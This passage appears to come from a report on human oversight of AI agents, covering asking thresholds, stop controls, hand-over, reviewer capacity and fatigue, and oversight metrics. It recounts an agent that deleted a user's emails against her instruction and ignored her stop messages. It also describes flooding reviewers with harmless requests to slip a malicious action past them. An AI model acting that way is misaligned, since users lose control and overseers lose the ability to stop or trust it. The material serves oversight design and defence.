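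Other researchers reward different things. *Asking What Matters* (2026) measures which kinds of missing information affect success in software work, then trains a model to ask about those. *CLEAT* (2026) reports a trained agent that asks about 85.6% of vague requests and correctly chooses whether to ask or proceed 83.95% of the time. It also found that methods with similar rates of asking could differ widely in how often they chose correctly, so a developer who tracks only the number of questions could mistake an agent that asks often for one that asks when it should.

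### Prediction sets

A statistical method can set the threshold for asking without relying on the model's confidence being accurate. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, applied one called conformal prediction to robots that use a language model to plan. In their example, a user asks a robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave when there is a plastic bowl and a metal one on the counter. The method works as follows:

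1. The language model writes four possible next steps, labelled A to D. The software adds E, "an option not listed here".
2. The model chooses a letter, and the probability it gives each letter becomes that option's score.
3. Before the robot goes into use, people label the correct option in 400 sample situations, and the software records the score that the model gave it each time.
4. The software sets a threshold that enough of those correct options reach. For a success rate of 85%, at least 341 of the 400 have to reach it. Ren and colleagues set it slightly lower still, to allow for chance in which 400 situations they had drawn.
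5. In a new situation, the robot keeps every option that scores at or above the threshold. These options are the prediction set.
6. If only one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person to choose, and the person can stop the robot if none of the options is right.

Suppose the threshold is 0.2, and the model gives 0.45 to the plastic bowl and 0.40 to the metal one. Both stay in the set, so the robot asks. If the user had said "the plastic bowl" and that option scored 0.9, the robot would act without asking.

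The correct option should then be in the set at least 85% of the time, even if the model's scores are poor. A worse model makes the robot ask more often. In tests on kitchen tasks, the robot needed help in 67% of cases with its usual model and 86% with GPT-3.5, which tended to favour options D and E. With either model, the robot chose a correct plan about 87% of the time.

For tasks with several steps, Ren and colleagues used the lowest score that the correct option received at any step, so that the guarantee covered the whole task. A robot arm sorting food by a person's preferences had a target success rate of 75% and succeeded in 74% of 50 trials, compared with 38% without help. It asked for help at 58% of steps and at least once in 92% of trials. So the method can meet a success target and still interrupt the user in almost every task.

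The guarantee also depends on conditions that are hard to meet outside a laboratory. The person must answer correctly, the robot must be able to carry out the plan, and new situations must resemble the 400 samples. In the kitchen, the robot completed only 76% of tasks, because it sometimes failed to carry out a correct plan. A coding agent that moves between companies would soon get requests unlike its samples. Option E gives some protection against an interpretation the model didn't generate, but only if the model gives E a high enough score.

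Later work tried to reduce the number of questions. *ConformalNL2LTL* (2025) describes a system that translates instructions into formal logic. When its prediction set contains more than one option, it consults a second model and keeps only the options that appear in both models' sets. It asks a person only if more than one remains. This saves the person's time when the models have different weaknesses, but helps little when both make the same mistake.

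*Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) questions how useful prediction sets are to the people who receive them, because it is unclear how a guaranteed success rate relates to their goals. In the microwave example, for instance, an 85% target counts putting a bowl in the wrong drawer and putting a metal bowl in the microwave as equal failures, though one takes seconds to correct and the other could start a fire. An operator could set a stricter target for dangerous tasks, but would then need a separate set of labelled situations for them.

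## Stopping a running agent and taking over its task

An agent may act without asking even when its user has told it to ask first. In February 2026, Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, was using OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people can direct by chat message. She asked it to suggest which emails in her inbox to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she told it to. It began deleting emails anyway, and she couldn't stop it from her phone.

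### The inbox incident

Yue had tried the agent on a test inbox for weeks, and it had worked well, according to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*. Her explanation, reproduced by Willison (2026), was that her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, which lost her instruction. In compaction, the software shortens a long conversation so that the model can still process it. The test inbox was presumably too small to trigger compaction, so testing there could not have revealed the problem.

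Willison also described Yue's screenshot of the chat, in which the agent was running commands to trash everything older than 15 February except a list of emails to keep. At 6:00 PM she asked what it was doing. Over the next three minutes she typed "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW", while the agent kept issuing commands. She then ran to the Mac mini that hosted the agent. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* quotes a later message in which she told the agent that it had stopped only when she killed all the processes on the machine.

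The instruction was a weak safeguard even before compaction removed it, because it was text in a conversation, which a model can misread or fail to follow. Yan cites the incident as evidence that an instruction in ordinary language does not necessarily enforce a limit. A standing rule requiring approval for every deletion would have survived compaction, because the harness, or a separate program between the agent and the email service, would have stored and applied it outside the conversation.

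Yue's messages from her phone probably had the same weakness. OpenClaw treats certain phrases as commands to stop and passes other messages to the model. Version 2026.2.24, which came out within days of the incident, added "stop openclaw" and "do not do that" to those phrases, according to its release notes (OpenClaw, 2026). This suggests that earlier versions treated at least two of her messages as ordinary conversation. *Streaming and queue mode*, a third-party guide, describes a default setting that held ordinary messages until the agent finished its turn. If Yue's agent used that setting, the model would have received her messages only after it had finished deleting. None of these sources confirms which version or setting she used.

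When Yue confronted the agent afterwards, it replied that it had violated her instruction and wouldn't do so again. That assurance was also only text in a conversation and did nothing to prevent another deletion.

### What a stop command has to do

A stop command must prevent the next action regardless of what the model outputs. The harness can do this by refusing to run any more of the model's tool calls. OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run* now lists twenty English phrases that stop a run, including all three that Yue typed. The phrase has to be the whole message, so "stop, that's my real inbox" would probably go to the model as a correction instead of stopping the run.

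A correction takes effect more slowly than a stop. By default, it reaches the model only after the running tools finish, as in Claude Code, according to OpenClaw's *Command queue*. If the model has requested ten deletions in sequence, the correction can cancel those that haven't started, but if it has requested them in parallel, all ten run. A stop button is safer than a stop phrase because a frightened user doesn't have to remember the right words. Replit's *Message Queue* describes separate controls for saving a message for later, sending it into the current turn and stopping the turn.

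The harness also has to handle queued messages. When a user stops a whole session, OpenClaw cancels these messages before it ends the active run. Ending the run first could let the next message start a new one.

Actions already under way are harder to stop. If the agent has sent an email service one request to delete 500 messages, cancelling the tool call on the user's computer may not stop the deletion. Interrupting an action can also do damage, such as leaving a database half converted to a new format. A program the agent started in the background may need its own stop command. OpenClaw's guide tells users to end such a program by asking the agent to run a "kill" command, which is a problem if the user has just stopped the agent because it wasn't following instructions.

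The stop must also reach any agents that the first one started. OpenClaw's *Sub-agent concurrency, recovery, and stopping* says that typing "/stop" in the chat cancels these agents and any they started. But an ordinary abort request from another program leaves them working if it doesn't name a particular run. They also keep working if the agent that started them finishes or times out.

Killing the processes, as Yue did, can be less final than an explicit stop. Under OpenClaw's current rules, agents started by another agent resume automatically after a restart if they were interrupted recently, even if a user killed the whole program. An explicit stop remains in force after a restart. According to Cloudflare's *Sub agents*, a forced stop on the company's hosting service ends a subordinate agent immediately, but the next call to that agent restarts it with its stored data intact. An operator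 should therefore also stop the agent making the calls.

Stopping an agent should leave a record of which actions finished, which the harness cancelled and which may still be running. OpenClaw reports how many subordinate agents stopped and how many did not, and treats an incomplete stop as an error. Its documentation warns that some clean-up may continue after OpenClaw acknowledges the request. A user who sees only "stopped" could start repairing an inbox while a script is still emptying it.

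### Pausing, cancelling, undoing and withdrawing access

People may say "stop" when they want any of four different things.

| Control | What it does | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | Holds the agent, with its work saved, until someone resumes it | The agent may continue with the same bad plan |
| Cancel | Ends the run | Completed actions remain in effect |
| Undo | Reverses completed actions where possible | A running agent may repeat them |
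| Withdraw access | Makes another system refuse the agent's requests | Completed actions remain, and other work that uses the same access may fail |

Revoking access is useful when the agent's own software isn't responding, because another system enforces the change. If Yue had been able to revoke the agent's access to her email account from her phone, further deletions would have failed even if the agent kept running. OpenClaw similarly checks the permissions of the people and devices that send it requests. A turn can continue after the user disconnects, but if an administrator revokes that user's permissions, OpenClaw blocks the turn's later actions.

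Undoing the agent's actions should come last, after it has stopped. The commands in Yue's screenshot moved emails to the trash, where email services usually keep them for a while, so she could probably have restored many of them. But if she had restored them while the agent was still running, it might have deleted them again.

### Whether an intervention is still possible

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes oversight capability from intervention feasibility. Oversight capability is a person's ability to intervene, which includes their authority, skill, willingness to act and understanding of the situation. Intervention feasibility is whether any available action would address the risk at that moment.

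Yue had the authority to stop the agent, understood what it was doing and tried to intervene within minutes, but nothing she could do from her phone worked. She needed a way to stop it remotely. At another company, the stop button might work, but the only employee watching might lack permission to press it. More training would not solve either problem.

Whether a user can stop an agent in time also depends on how quickly the agent acts. Suppose an agent deletes one email a second and the user notices after 20 seconds. If stopping it takes 5 more seconds, the user loses 25 emails. If stopping it takes three more minutes because the user has to get to another computer, the user loses 200. An operator can estimate this delay before giving an agent access, and can reduce the loss by limiting how many emails the agent may delete per minute.

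The framework came out of a seminar of researchers from computing, psychology, law and other fields. They applied a template based on it to four cases: hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, the template revealed that two people were responsible for oversight and each might leave it to the other. Nobody has yet shown that using the framework reduces harm, so for now it is mainly useful for finding gaps like this one.

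Some products make agents difficult to stop. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined public information about 30 widely used agents up to the end of 2025. Twenty had a documented way to pause or stop the agent. Four (Alibaba MobileAgent, HubSpot Breeze, IBM watsonx and n8n) could run autonomously but had no documented way to stop them. On some business platforms, the only options were to stop all of a customer's agents at once or to withdraw the deployed agent. Employees will probably hesitate to stop one agent if they have to stop every agent in the company to do it.

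Staufer and colleagues did not test the agents, and only four companies sent substantive comments on their entries. Some agents may therefore have stop controls that the researchers couldn't find. A documented control might also fail to stop background programs or other agents, so an operator should test it on a harmless long-running task.

### Another attempt or a person

After stopping an agent, or after the agent reports that it has failed, someone has to decide whether it should try again. Let h be the cost of a person finishing the task and k the cost of another attempt by the agent. Let d be the expected harm from that attempt and q its chance of success. If the agent tries once more and a person finishes the task should it fail, the average cost is

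k + d + (1 − q)h

Handing over immediately costs h. Another attempt is therefore worthwhile only if

k + d < qh

Suppose a person would need an hour to do the task, costing 60 dollars, while another attempt by the agent costs 3 dollars and carries 2 dollars of expected harm. If the attempt has a 20% chance of success, it saves 12 dollars of the person's time on average for a total cost of 5 dollars, so the agent should retry. At a 5% chance, it saves only 3 dollars, so the person should take over. The two choices cost the same on average when the chance of success is about 8.3%.

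The chance of success usually falls after each failure, because a failure is evidence that the agent can't do the task. Suppose half the tasks of a certain kind are impossible for an agent, and it has a 40% chance of success on each attempt at the others. Nobody can tell beforehand which tasks are which. The chance of success is 20% on the first attempt and, if the agent keeps failing, 15% on the second, about 11% on the third and about 7% on the fourth. With the costs above, a person should take over after three failures. This costs about 49 dollars per task on average, compared with 60 if the person does everything.

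Failed attempts can also make the person's job harder. If each failure added 10 dollars of clean-up, an attempt with a 20% chance of success would cost 13 dollars on average and save 12, so handing over would be slightly cheaper. The person's work also costs more if they get out of practice from only supervising. And the rule only works if someone can tell when the agent has failed, because an agent that wrongly reports success will not trigger another attempt or a takeover.

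### Brief help and full takeover

Sometimes a person can help the agent with one step instead of taking over the whole task. Suppose the agent has a 5% chance of success because it can't operate a menu on a website. If a person spends $2 of their time choosing the right item, and this raises the chance to 50%, helping and retrying costs $37 on average, compared with $60 for a full takeover.

Studies of web agents suggest that brief help is often enough. *CowPilot* (Huq, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a browsing tool in which the agent proposes each step and the user can pause the agent, reject the step or take a different one. In case studies on five websites, people and the agent together completed 95% of tasks, with people taking 15.2% of the steps. The test was small, and the users were present throughout, so their share of the steps leaves out the time they spent watching.

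*Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues, 2026) used the same tool to study when people step in. Twenty participants each did ten set tasks, such as finding a used car, and ten of their own choice. People took an average of 1.6 steps per set task, and the agent took 7.1. On the tasks they chose, people took 0.9 and the agent took 6.1. These averages imply about 500 human steps in total, but the paper also reports 1,476, so the exact amount of help is uncertain.

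Participants stepped in to correct mistakes, break the agent out of loops and operate parts of a website it couldn't handle. They also stepped in because of preferences they hadn't mentioned. For example, some didn't think to name a brand of toothpaste until they saw the agent choosing one. Some stopped the agent before it made a mistake, especially if they had already needed to repeat the task or a mistake would have been hard to undo.

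Guo and colleagues sorted the participants into four groups. "Hands-off" users rarely or never intervened. "Collaborative" users intervened fairly early, for a few steps, and consistently returned control. "Hands-on" users intervened often and sometimes returned control. "Takeover" users intervened rarely and late, and usually finished the task themselves. The researchers chose the number of groups, and with 20 participants each group is small. They counted control as returned only if the agent took another step afterwards, so a user whose correction happened to complete the task would look like someone who had taken over.

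They then trained models to predict when a user would step in, so that the agent could ask for help at that point. Because people intervened at only about one step in seven, a program that always predicted no intervention was correct for 85.3% of steps. The best trained model had the same accuracy. It identified some interventions, but scored only 0.30 out of 1 on a measure that accounts for both missed interventions and false alarms. That score is too low for an operator to rely on the model to decide when a person is needed.

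Sixteen people rated an agent that asked for help at the predicted moments 36.8% higher than participants had rated the original tool. But only four of the sixteen had used both versions, and the researchers did not assign people to versions at random. The ratings measure satisfaction, not whether the agent asked at the right times or whether users completed more tasks.

### What the person needs at takeover

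Gaube and colleagues point out that a person must understand the situation to take over safely. Someone who has watched every step may need only a short note, but someone who joins halfway through needs much more, as when a customer-service agent fails to refund a customer for a broken kettle and passes the case to an employee.

| What the person needs | Example |
|---|---|
| The goal | The customer wants a refund and has refused a replacement |
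| Actions taken | The agent requested the refund twice and promised the customer an answer by Friday |
| Current state | No money has gone out, but the stock system lists the kettle as returned |
| Reason for the hand-over | The payment system rejected both requests because the customer's card has expired |
| Remaining choices | Pay to another card, which needs a supervisor's approval, or offer store credit |

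An employee who doesn't know the goal might offer the replacement that the customer has already refused. Without the list of actions, they might miss the promise about Friday or try the same card a third time. If they know the reason for the hand-over, they don't have to diagnose the problem again, and they can tell whether they have to supply information, permission or skill.

The harness should fill in the list of actions from its own log. An agent can write a useful summary of the goal and the remaining choices, but the summary may leave out whatever the agent has misunderstood or lost. If compaction has removed an instruction, a summary of the shortened conversation will probably omit it too. The hand-over should therefore include the customer's original request word for word. It should also mark any action whose result is uncertain, such as a payment request that timed out, because repeating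 it could pay the customer twice.

The employee may want to return part of the work after the difficult step. For example, the employee could pay the refund, then have the agent email the customer and close the case. The agent needs a record of what the employee did, and it should check the order again before acting. Otherwise it might act as if no refund had been paid and request another. The web agent that Guo and colleagues used received a fresh view of the page before each step, along with a history of its own actions and the user's.

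The employee should also decide what the agent may do from that point. If the agent only needs to send an email, the employee can remove its access to the payment system before restarting it. A chat instruction not to issue more refunds would be less reliable, because compaction could remove it, as it removed Yue's.

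## How much a reviewer can handle

A hand-over policy has to fit the number of people available to answer. Suppose a company runs 50 agents that each make 20 tool calls an hour, and the harness escalates 10% of those calls. Reviewers then receive 100 requests an hour. At two minutes each, that is 200 minutes of work every hour, or 3.3 reviewers working without a break. Four reviewers would each be busy 83% of the time, so a company that wants to keep that figure at or below 80% needs five.

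Small changes in the policy change how many reviewers are needed. If the harness escalated 7% of calls instead of 10%, there would be 70 requests an hour, and three reviewers could answer them and be busy 78% of the time. At the 10% rate, adding 17 seconds of reading to each request, as the fullest prompt did in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, would take up almost half of another reviewer's time.

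### Why waiting times rise so steeply

Reviewers need spare capacity because requests arrive unevenly and idle time can't be saved for a busy period. Suppose 100 requests arrive each hour and a burst leaves another 20 waiting. Four reviewers can answer 120 requests an hour, so they need an hour to clear the backlog. Five can answer 150 and clear it in 24 minutes. As reviewers get closer to full capacity, each backlog lasts longer, and the next burst is more likely to arrive before they have cleared it.

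For a single reviewer, the standard queueing formula gives the average wait as

s × u / (1 − u)

where s is the average review time and u is the share of time the reviewer is busy. With two-minute reviews, the wait is 2 minutes at 50% busy, 8 minutes at 80%, 18 minutes at 90% and 38 minutes at 95%. Several reviewers who share one queue do better, because any of them can take the next request, but the same steep rise appears closer to full use.

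| Reviewers | Share of time busy at 100 requests an hour | Average wait at 100 requests an hour | Average wait at 115 requests an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Overloaded | Keeps growing | Keeps growing |
| 4 | 83% | 2 minutes | 11 minutes |
| 5 | 67% | 24 seconds | 51 seconds |

With four reviewers, a 15% increase in requests makes the wait more than five times as long. With three reviewers, the backlog grows by 10 requests an hour, so a request arriving at the end of an eight-hour day would wait about 53 minutes.

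These figures assume that requests arrive independently and that review times vary widely. Requests from agents often aren't independent. If a storage service changes its address, all 50 agents may ask about it within minutes, and the wait will be longer than the formula predicts. An agent usually stops making requests while it waits, which keeps the queue from growing without limit, but the company loses the time that agents spend idle.

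### When nobody answers

Some requests will get no answer because the reviewer is in a meeting or has gone home. An action that needs approval should then stay blocked. If the harness ran such actions after ten minutes without an answer, they would go unreviewed during the busiest hours. An agent following hidden instructions could also get a harmful action through by sending enough harmless requests to keep the reviewers occupied.

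While the agent waits for a reviewer's answer, it can do any work that doesn't depend on it. If the reviewer doesn't answer by a deadline, the harness can pass the request to a second person. If that person doesn't answer either, the harness should withdraw the request, save the agent's work and list the action as not done. Withdrawing the request prevents someone from approving it later without a fresh check. The deadline should depend on how much harm the delay could do, so a request about a failing website might go to a second person after two minutes and one about old files after a day.

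A question about a missing fact can have a different default. If nobody says which date format a report should use, the agent can choose one, finish the report and state its choice, because the format is easy to change. But if the question is which of two customers should receive a refund, the agent should wait for an answer.

Blocking can also do harm when the agent is partway through a task. For example, an agent replacing a website's software may leave the site offline while it waits for approval of the next step. Before the work starts, the operator should choose and approve a fallback, such as restoring the previous version.

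### Ranking requests by benefit per minute

When reviewers can't answer everything, they should start with the requests where a minute of their time prevents the most loss. The rule for a single action gives the loss that a review prevents as prL, the chance of harm times the catch rate times the size of the loss. Dividing by the length of the review gives the benefit per minute. Suppose a reviewer has one hour and these requests are waiting:

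| Request | Number waiting | Chance of harm | Loss if harmful | Catch rate | Minutes each | Loss prevented per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete old project files | 6 | 5% | $1,000 | 60% | 3 | $10 |
| Email a customer | 15 | 2% | $500 | 90% | 1 | $9 |
| Change the billing code | 3 | 2% | $10,000 | 50% | 20 | $5 |
| Install a software package | 20 | 1% | $2,000 | 10% | 1 | $2 |

A reviewer who works down the table has time for all the deletions and emails, one billing change and seven packages, which prevents $429 of expected loss. Starting with the requests that could cause the largest loss would fill the whole hour with billing code and prevent $300. Taking requests in order of arrival would prevent about $348 on average. The estimates don't have to be precise, since packages would still come last even if their figure were twice as high.

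The ranking also shows what a busy reviewer's time is worth. Reviews in the last minutes of this hour prevent $2 of loss per minute, so a request that would prevent only $1.50 per minute should not replace them, even if the reviewer earns $1 per minute. The same request could be worth reviewing on a quiet day.

All this applies to actions that would run if nobody reviewed them. Actions that always need approval cause no harm while they wait, so reviewers should rank them by how much the delay matters.

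With several reviewers, the company also has to decide who gets which request. Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024) point out in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* that if one expert is better than everyone else at everything, most earlier methods would send that expert every case. Their method takes a batch of cases, such as a day's work, and the number of cases each person can handle. One model estimates how likely the software is to decide each case correctly, and another estimates the same for each person. A solver then looks for the assignment with the best expected results within everyone's limits.

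The test used bank-account applications that an automated screen had flagged as possible fraud, and it penalized a missed fraud more than a false alarm. The method reduced the average penalty for wrong decisions by 8.4%. But the nine fraud analysts were simulated, and their accuracy didn't fall as they worked. The limit on cases only capped the number each analyst received.

### Reviewing work in larger pieces

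Reviewers can also handle more if related requests reach them together. Suppose a two-minute review consists of 90 seconds finding out what the agent is doing and 30 seconds judging the action. Reviewing five requests from the same job would then take 10 minutes separately but 4 minutes as a group. If all 100 requests an hour came in groups of five, they would take 80 minutes of review instead of 200, and two reviewers could answer them and be busy 67% of the time.

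A reviewer who sees the requests together can also spot a harmful combination that no single request would show. But the agent must be able to prepare all five actions before running any, and the reviewer must be able to refuse one without refusing the rest. If a single button covers the whole group, the reviewer could approve a bad deletion along with four harmless edits.

An agent can work on a copy of the files and present only the finished result. If it makes 200 edits and the harness would have escalated 20 of them, one 15-minute review replaces 40 minutes of prompts. This suits work that nobody else sees until the review. It can't replace approval for emails, payments or deletions on shared systems, which take effect at once.

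### A company that doubled its output

Software developers already review finished work when they check a colleague's pull request before merging it into the main code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied what happened to this review at a mid-sized software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double merged pull requests per person within a year. The study used records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

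Active developers wrote an average of 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. The company also grew, so total pull requests rose 3.1-fold, while the number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold.

| Measure | Early in the study | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written human comment | About 39% | About 21% |
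| Pull requests that people only approved, without comment | About 50% | About 50% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |

He and colleagues report that the load per reviewer doubled, which matches the total number of pull requests divided by the number of reviewers. Since a smaller share received human review, the number each person reviewed probably rose by about 60%. Almost all of that increase came from approvals without comment, which roughly doubled for the typical reviewer. The number of pull requests they commented on stayed at about three a month. The median pull request also grew from 35 to 61 changed lines, so each one took more reading.

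A reviewer who approves without comment may have read the code carefully and found nothing wrong. Still, the number of commented reviews stayed flat, which suggests that people had little extra time for detailed checking. The company filled the gap with automated reviewers. Late in the study, it also began letting some pull requests through with only automated approval, so part of the decline in human review was deliberate.

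The share of pull requests that undid earlier work fell slightly. He and colleagues describe the share that developers merged as stable, although it fell from 91% to 85%. They take these figures as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. The figures can't show that the lost review was unnecessary, because a team only undoes mistakes it notices. Defects that surface months later, or code that becomes harder to maintain, would not appear in them.

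The study covers one company with unlimited AI budgets and a public target, and the researchers don't claim to have isolated what caused the changes in review. Still, a company planning something similar could face much longer waits for review. If a reviewer who is busy 45% of the time receives twice the work, the average wait becomes 11 times as long under the queueing formula. He and colleagues advise companies to set targets for review as well as output, decide beforehand which changes can go ahead without human review, and keep track of the code that nobody reads.

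Data from public code projects supports this, with some complications. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations and reports that people reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no trace of AI. The rate for those with AI was typically 8.1 percentage points lower, but the gap vanished when the analysis weighted the figures by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific people account for much of it. The rate fell below 30% for "fleet operators", apparently developers who run many agents at once. Colleagues were already reviewing only about 50% of these developers' pull requests in early 2024, before they had such agents. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79% of merged open-source pull requests written by a person with AI had no review or comment from anyone else.

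### A model of a tiring reviewer

In Anthropic's experiment, testers caught 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and 5% after 50 or more prompts. The queueing arithmetic doesn't account for such a drop, since it counts the hundredth review of the day as equal to the first. If reviewing wears people down, sending them more actions could let more harm through. Turan simulated this possibility.

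It uses the same 125 coding-agent actions for which Turan's penalties favoured escalating almost everything. That result assumed a reviewer who never misses anything, and the simulation replaces this reviewer with one who tires:

1. Software gives each action a risk score from 0 to 100 and escalates those at or above a threshold.
2. The reviewer catches every dangerous action for the first C reviews.
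3. After that, the chance of catching a dangerous action falls by 2 percentage points with each review, until it reaches 20%.
4. The simulation adds up the dangerous actions that ran without review and those that the tired reviewer approved.
5. Turan repeats this for different thresholds to find the escalation rate that lets the least danger through.

As a formula, the reviewer's reliability after ℓ reviews is

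r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

With C at 25, the reviewer is 80% reliable at the 35th review, 50% at the 50th and 20% from the 65th onwards. Each of the five reviewers in the opening example answers 20 requests an hour. If they tired at this rate, they would start to miss things after an hour and a quarter and fall to 20% reliability two hours later.

| Reviews before reliability falls (C) | Best escalation rate | Dangerous actions let through at that rate | Dangerous actions let through if everything is escalated |
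|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Every harmless action sent to the reviewer uses up some of their attention, so they are more tired when a dangerous one arrives. Harm is therefore lowest when the software escalates 64% to 72% of actions, rather than all of them.

Turan acknowledges assuming this decline rather than measuring it in people. Any model in which reliability falls far enough will tend to give a similar result, so the simulation isn't evidence that real reviewers behave this way. The set of 125 actions is also small and unusual, since Turan labeled 83 of them dangerous. Those labels are debatable, because a language model playing three reviewers produced only moderate agreement among them (a kappa of 0.52). The simulation also doesn't use Turan's penalties, so missing an action that only needed approval counts as much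 as missing a catastrophic one.

The order of review also matters. If the reviewer could see the riskiest actions first, adding more reviews at the end could not make the earlier ones worse, so full escalation would let through no more danger than a lower rate. Agents propose actions throughout the day, so nobody can sort them perfectly, but a queue ranked by risk would still avoid some of the harm in the model without skipping any reviews.

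Turan also simulated an attacker who hides one malicious action among harmless ones to tire the reviewer. With C at 25 and a policy that escalates 88% of routine actions, 50 harmless actions give the attack a 40% chance of success. If the policy escalates only 26% of routine actions, the attack fails until the attacker has sent about 100 harmless actions. This protection works only if the malicious action still scores high enough to reach the reviewer. A limit on how many requests one agent can send would help under either policy.

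Turan credits the idea of limited capacity to Alves and colleagues, and the idea of a tiring reviewer to *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026). That paper's method, FALCON, decides whether a person or a model should classify each image, based partly on how many images the person has already handled. The simulated person improves briefly while warming up, then gets worse. On four image datasets, FALCON was about 1 to 3 percentage points more accurate than the best method that ignored fatigue, averaged over different ways of dividing the work.

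Zhang and colleagues also ran a simulation using the decline that earlier researchers had measured in people reading mammograms, whose rate of correct recalls fell from 78% to 66% over 100 readings. Each extra reading lowers reliability by about 0.12 percentage points, compared with 2 points in Turan's model. With a decline this slow, the best policy for the same 125 actions would probably be to escalate nearly all of them. The best escalation rate therefore depends heavily on how fast people tire, which nobody has measured in detail for people who approve agents' actions.

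### Losing attention and skill

Reviewers can recover from a session's fatigue overnight, but *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that overseeing agents also does lasting damage. An agent produces plans, tool calls and explanations faster than anyone can read them, and most need no correction, so people start approving them quickly and out of habit. The agent also does the work that used to keep their skills sharp. When something goes wrong, they may no longer know the task well enough to notice or take over. Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in industrial automation in 1983 as an irony of automation.

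The authors also describe how the damage could reinforce itself. Developers often train and evaluate agents partly on whether users approve of the results. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training could favour confident summaries and simplified plans, which would make careful review even harder. The authors present this as a risk and don't show that it has happened.

As evidence, they cite an observational study of doctors who may have lost skill at colonoscopy after working with AI, and early findings of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a chatbot. On agents specifically, they cite research on experienced developers who treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do and assumed code was correct if it passed its tests. They also quote developers who find supervising agents dull.

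This evidence supports the claim about attention better than the claim about skill. Developers take shortcuts, and Anthropic's testers missed most dangerous commands. But the colonoscopy study can't rule out other causes of the doctors' decline, and a brain recording made during essay writing doesn't show whether the writer would miss a dangerous command. None of these studies measured whether people catch fewer errors after supervising agents for months.

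Mitchell and colleagues propose remedies for both problems:

- To protect attention, companies can schedule breaks, rotate people between tasks and have agents present related actions in one batch. Software can also ask reviewers to record their own judgement before they see the agent's.
- To protect skill, people can regularly do the task without AI and train in the errors that agents tend to make.
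- To detect a decline, a company can plant known errors in the agent's work, and give a reviewer who misses them a break, different work or more training. It can also watch for reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same.
- To remove reasons to approve carelessly, a company can drop output targets for reviewers and choose people who gain nothing from an approval.

The paper acknowledges that monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance and that managers could use the data to judge employees. Reviewers who know they are being timed may also leave each request open for longer.

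Most of these remedies take reviewers' time, so the staffing calculation should include them. If the five reviewers in the opening example take a ten-minute break every hour, they will be busy for 80% of the remaining time. If they also spend a tenth of that remaining time practising without AI, the figure rises to 89%, and the company needs a sixth reviewer to bring it below 80%.

Some critics expect people to adapt to agents as they did to search engines. The authors reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, whereas an agent asks the user to authorise actions while a long plan is under way. They accept that better displays would help, but doubt that any display can fix a session that has gone on too long. Other critics think well-trained agents will soon need no supervision. The authors respond that such training often relies on human approval, and that tired people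 are poor judges.

Their list draws on research in other fields, and they call for studies of how well these measures work with agents. A company could run such a study by giving half its reviewers regular breaks and planting the same known errors in both groups' work. If reviewers normally caught 14% of the planted errors, the company would need to plant roughly 600 in each group's work to reliably detect an improvement to 20%.

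## What override and interrupt rates measure

Planting errors to test reviewers takes preparation, so many companies will instead judge them by counts the software already records, such as how often people refuse an action or stop the agent. These counts are easy to misread because a good agent with careful reviewers can produce the same figure as a bad agent with inattentive ones.

### Six rates and what to divide by

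| Rate | What to count | What to divide by |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | Proposed actions that a person allowed unchanged | Proposed actions that a person answered |
| Override rate | Decisions that a person rejected or changed | Decisions that a person reviewed |
| Interrupt rate | Turns that a person stopped | All turns |
| Question rate | Turns that ended with a question from the agent | All turns |
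| Escalation rate | Actions, sessions or tasks passed to a person | All actions, sessions or tasks |
| Takeover rate | Tasks that a person finished in place of the agent | All tasks the agent started |

For approval prompts, the approval and override rates add up to 100% only if the team counts every answer in exactly one of them. A user who removes some branches from a deletion list and then clicks "allow" has overridden the agent, but software that logs only the click would record an approval. Unanswered prompts belong in neither rate and need a separate count.

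The choice of unit can change a figure much more than that. Suppose an agent works on 100 tasks in a month and makes 4,000 tool calls, of which the harness passes 60 to a person.

| Unit | Total | Number with at least one escalated call | Escalation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action | 4,000 | 60 | 1.5% |
| Turn | 400 | 48 | 12% |
| Session | 125 | 35 | 28% |
| Task | 100 | 30 | 30% |

A vendor could accurately advertise that this agent needs a person for 1.5% of its actions, even though nearly a third of its users' tasks get held up.

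Interrupt rates also depend on how long turns are. If a user stops the agent about once every 200 tool calls, the interrupt rate is about 5% when turns last 10 calls and about 10% when they last 20. The rate doubles even though the user steps in equally often per call. A team whose agents take on longer jobs should therefore also track interrupts per hour or per 100 actions.

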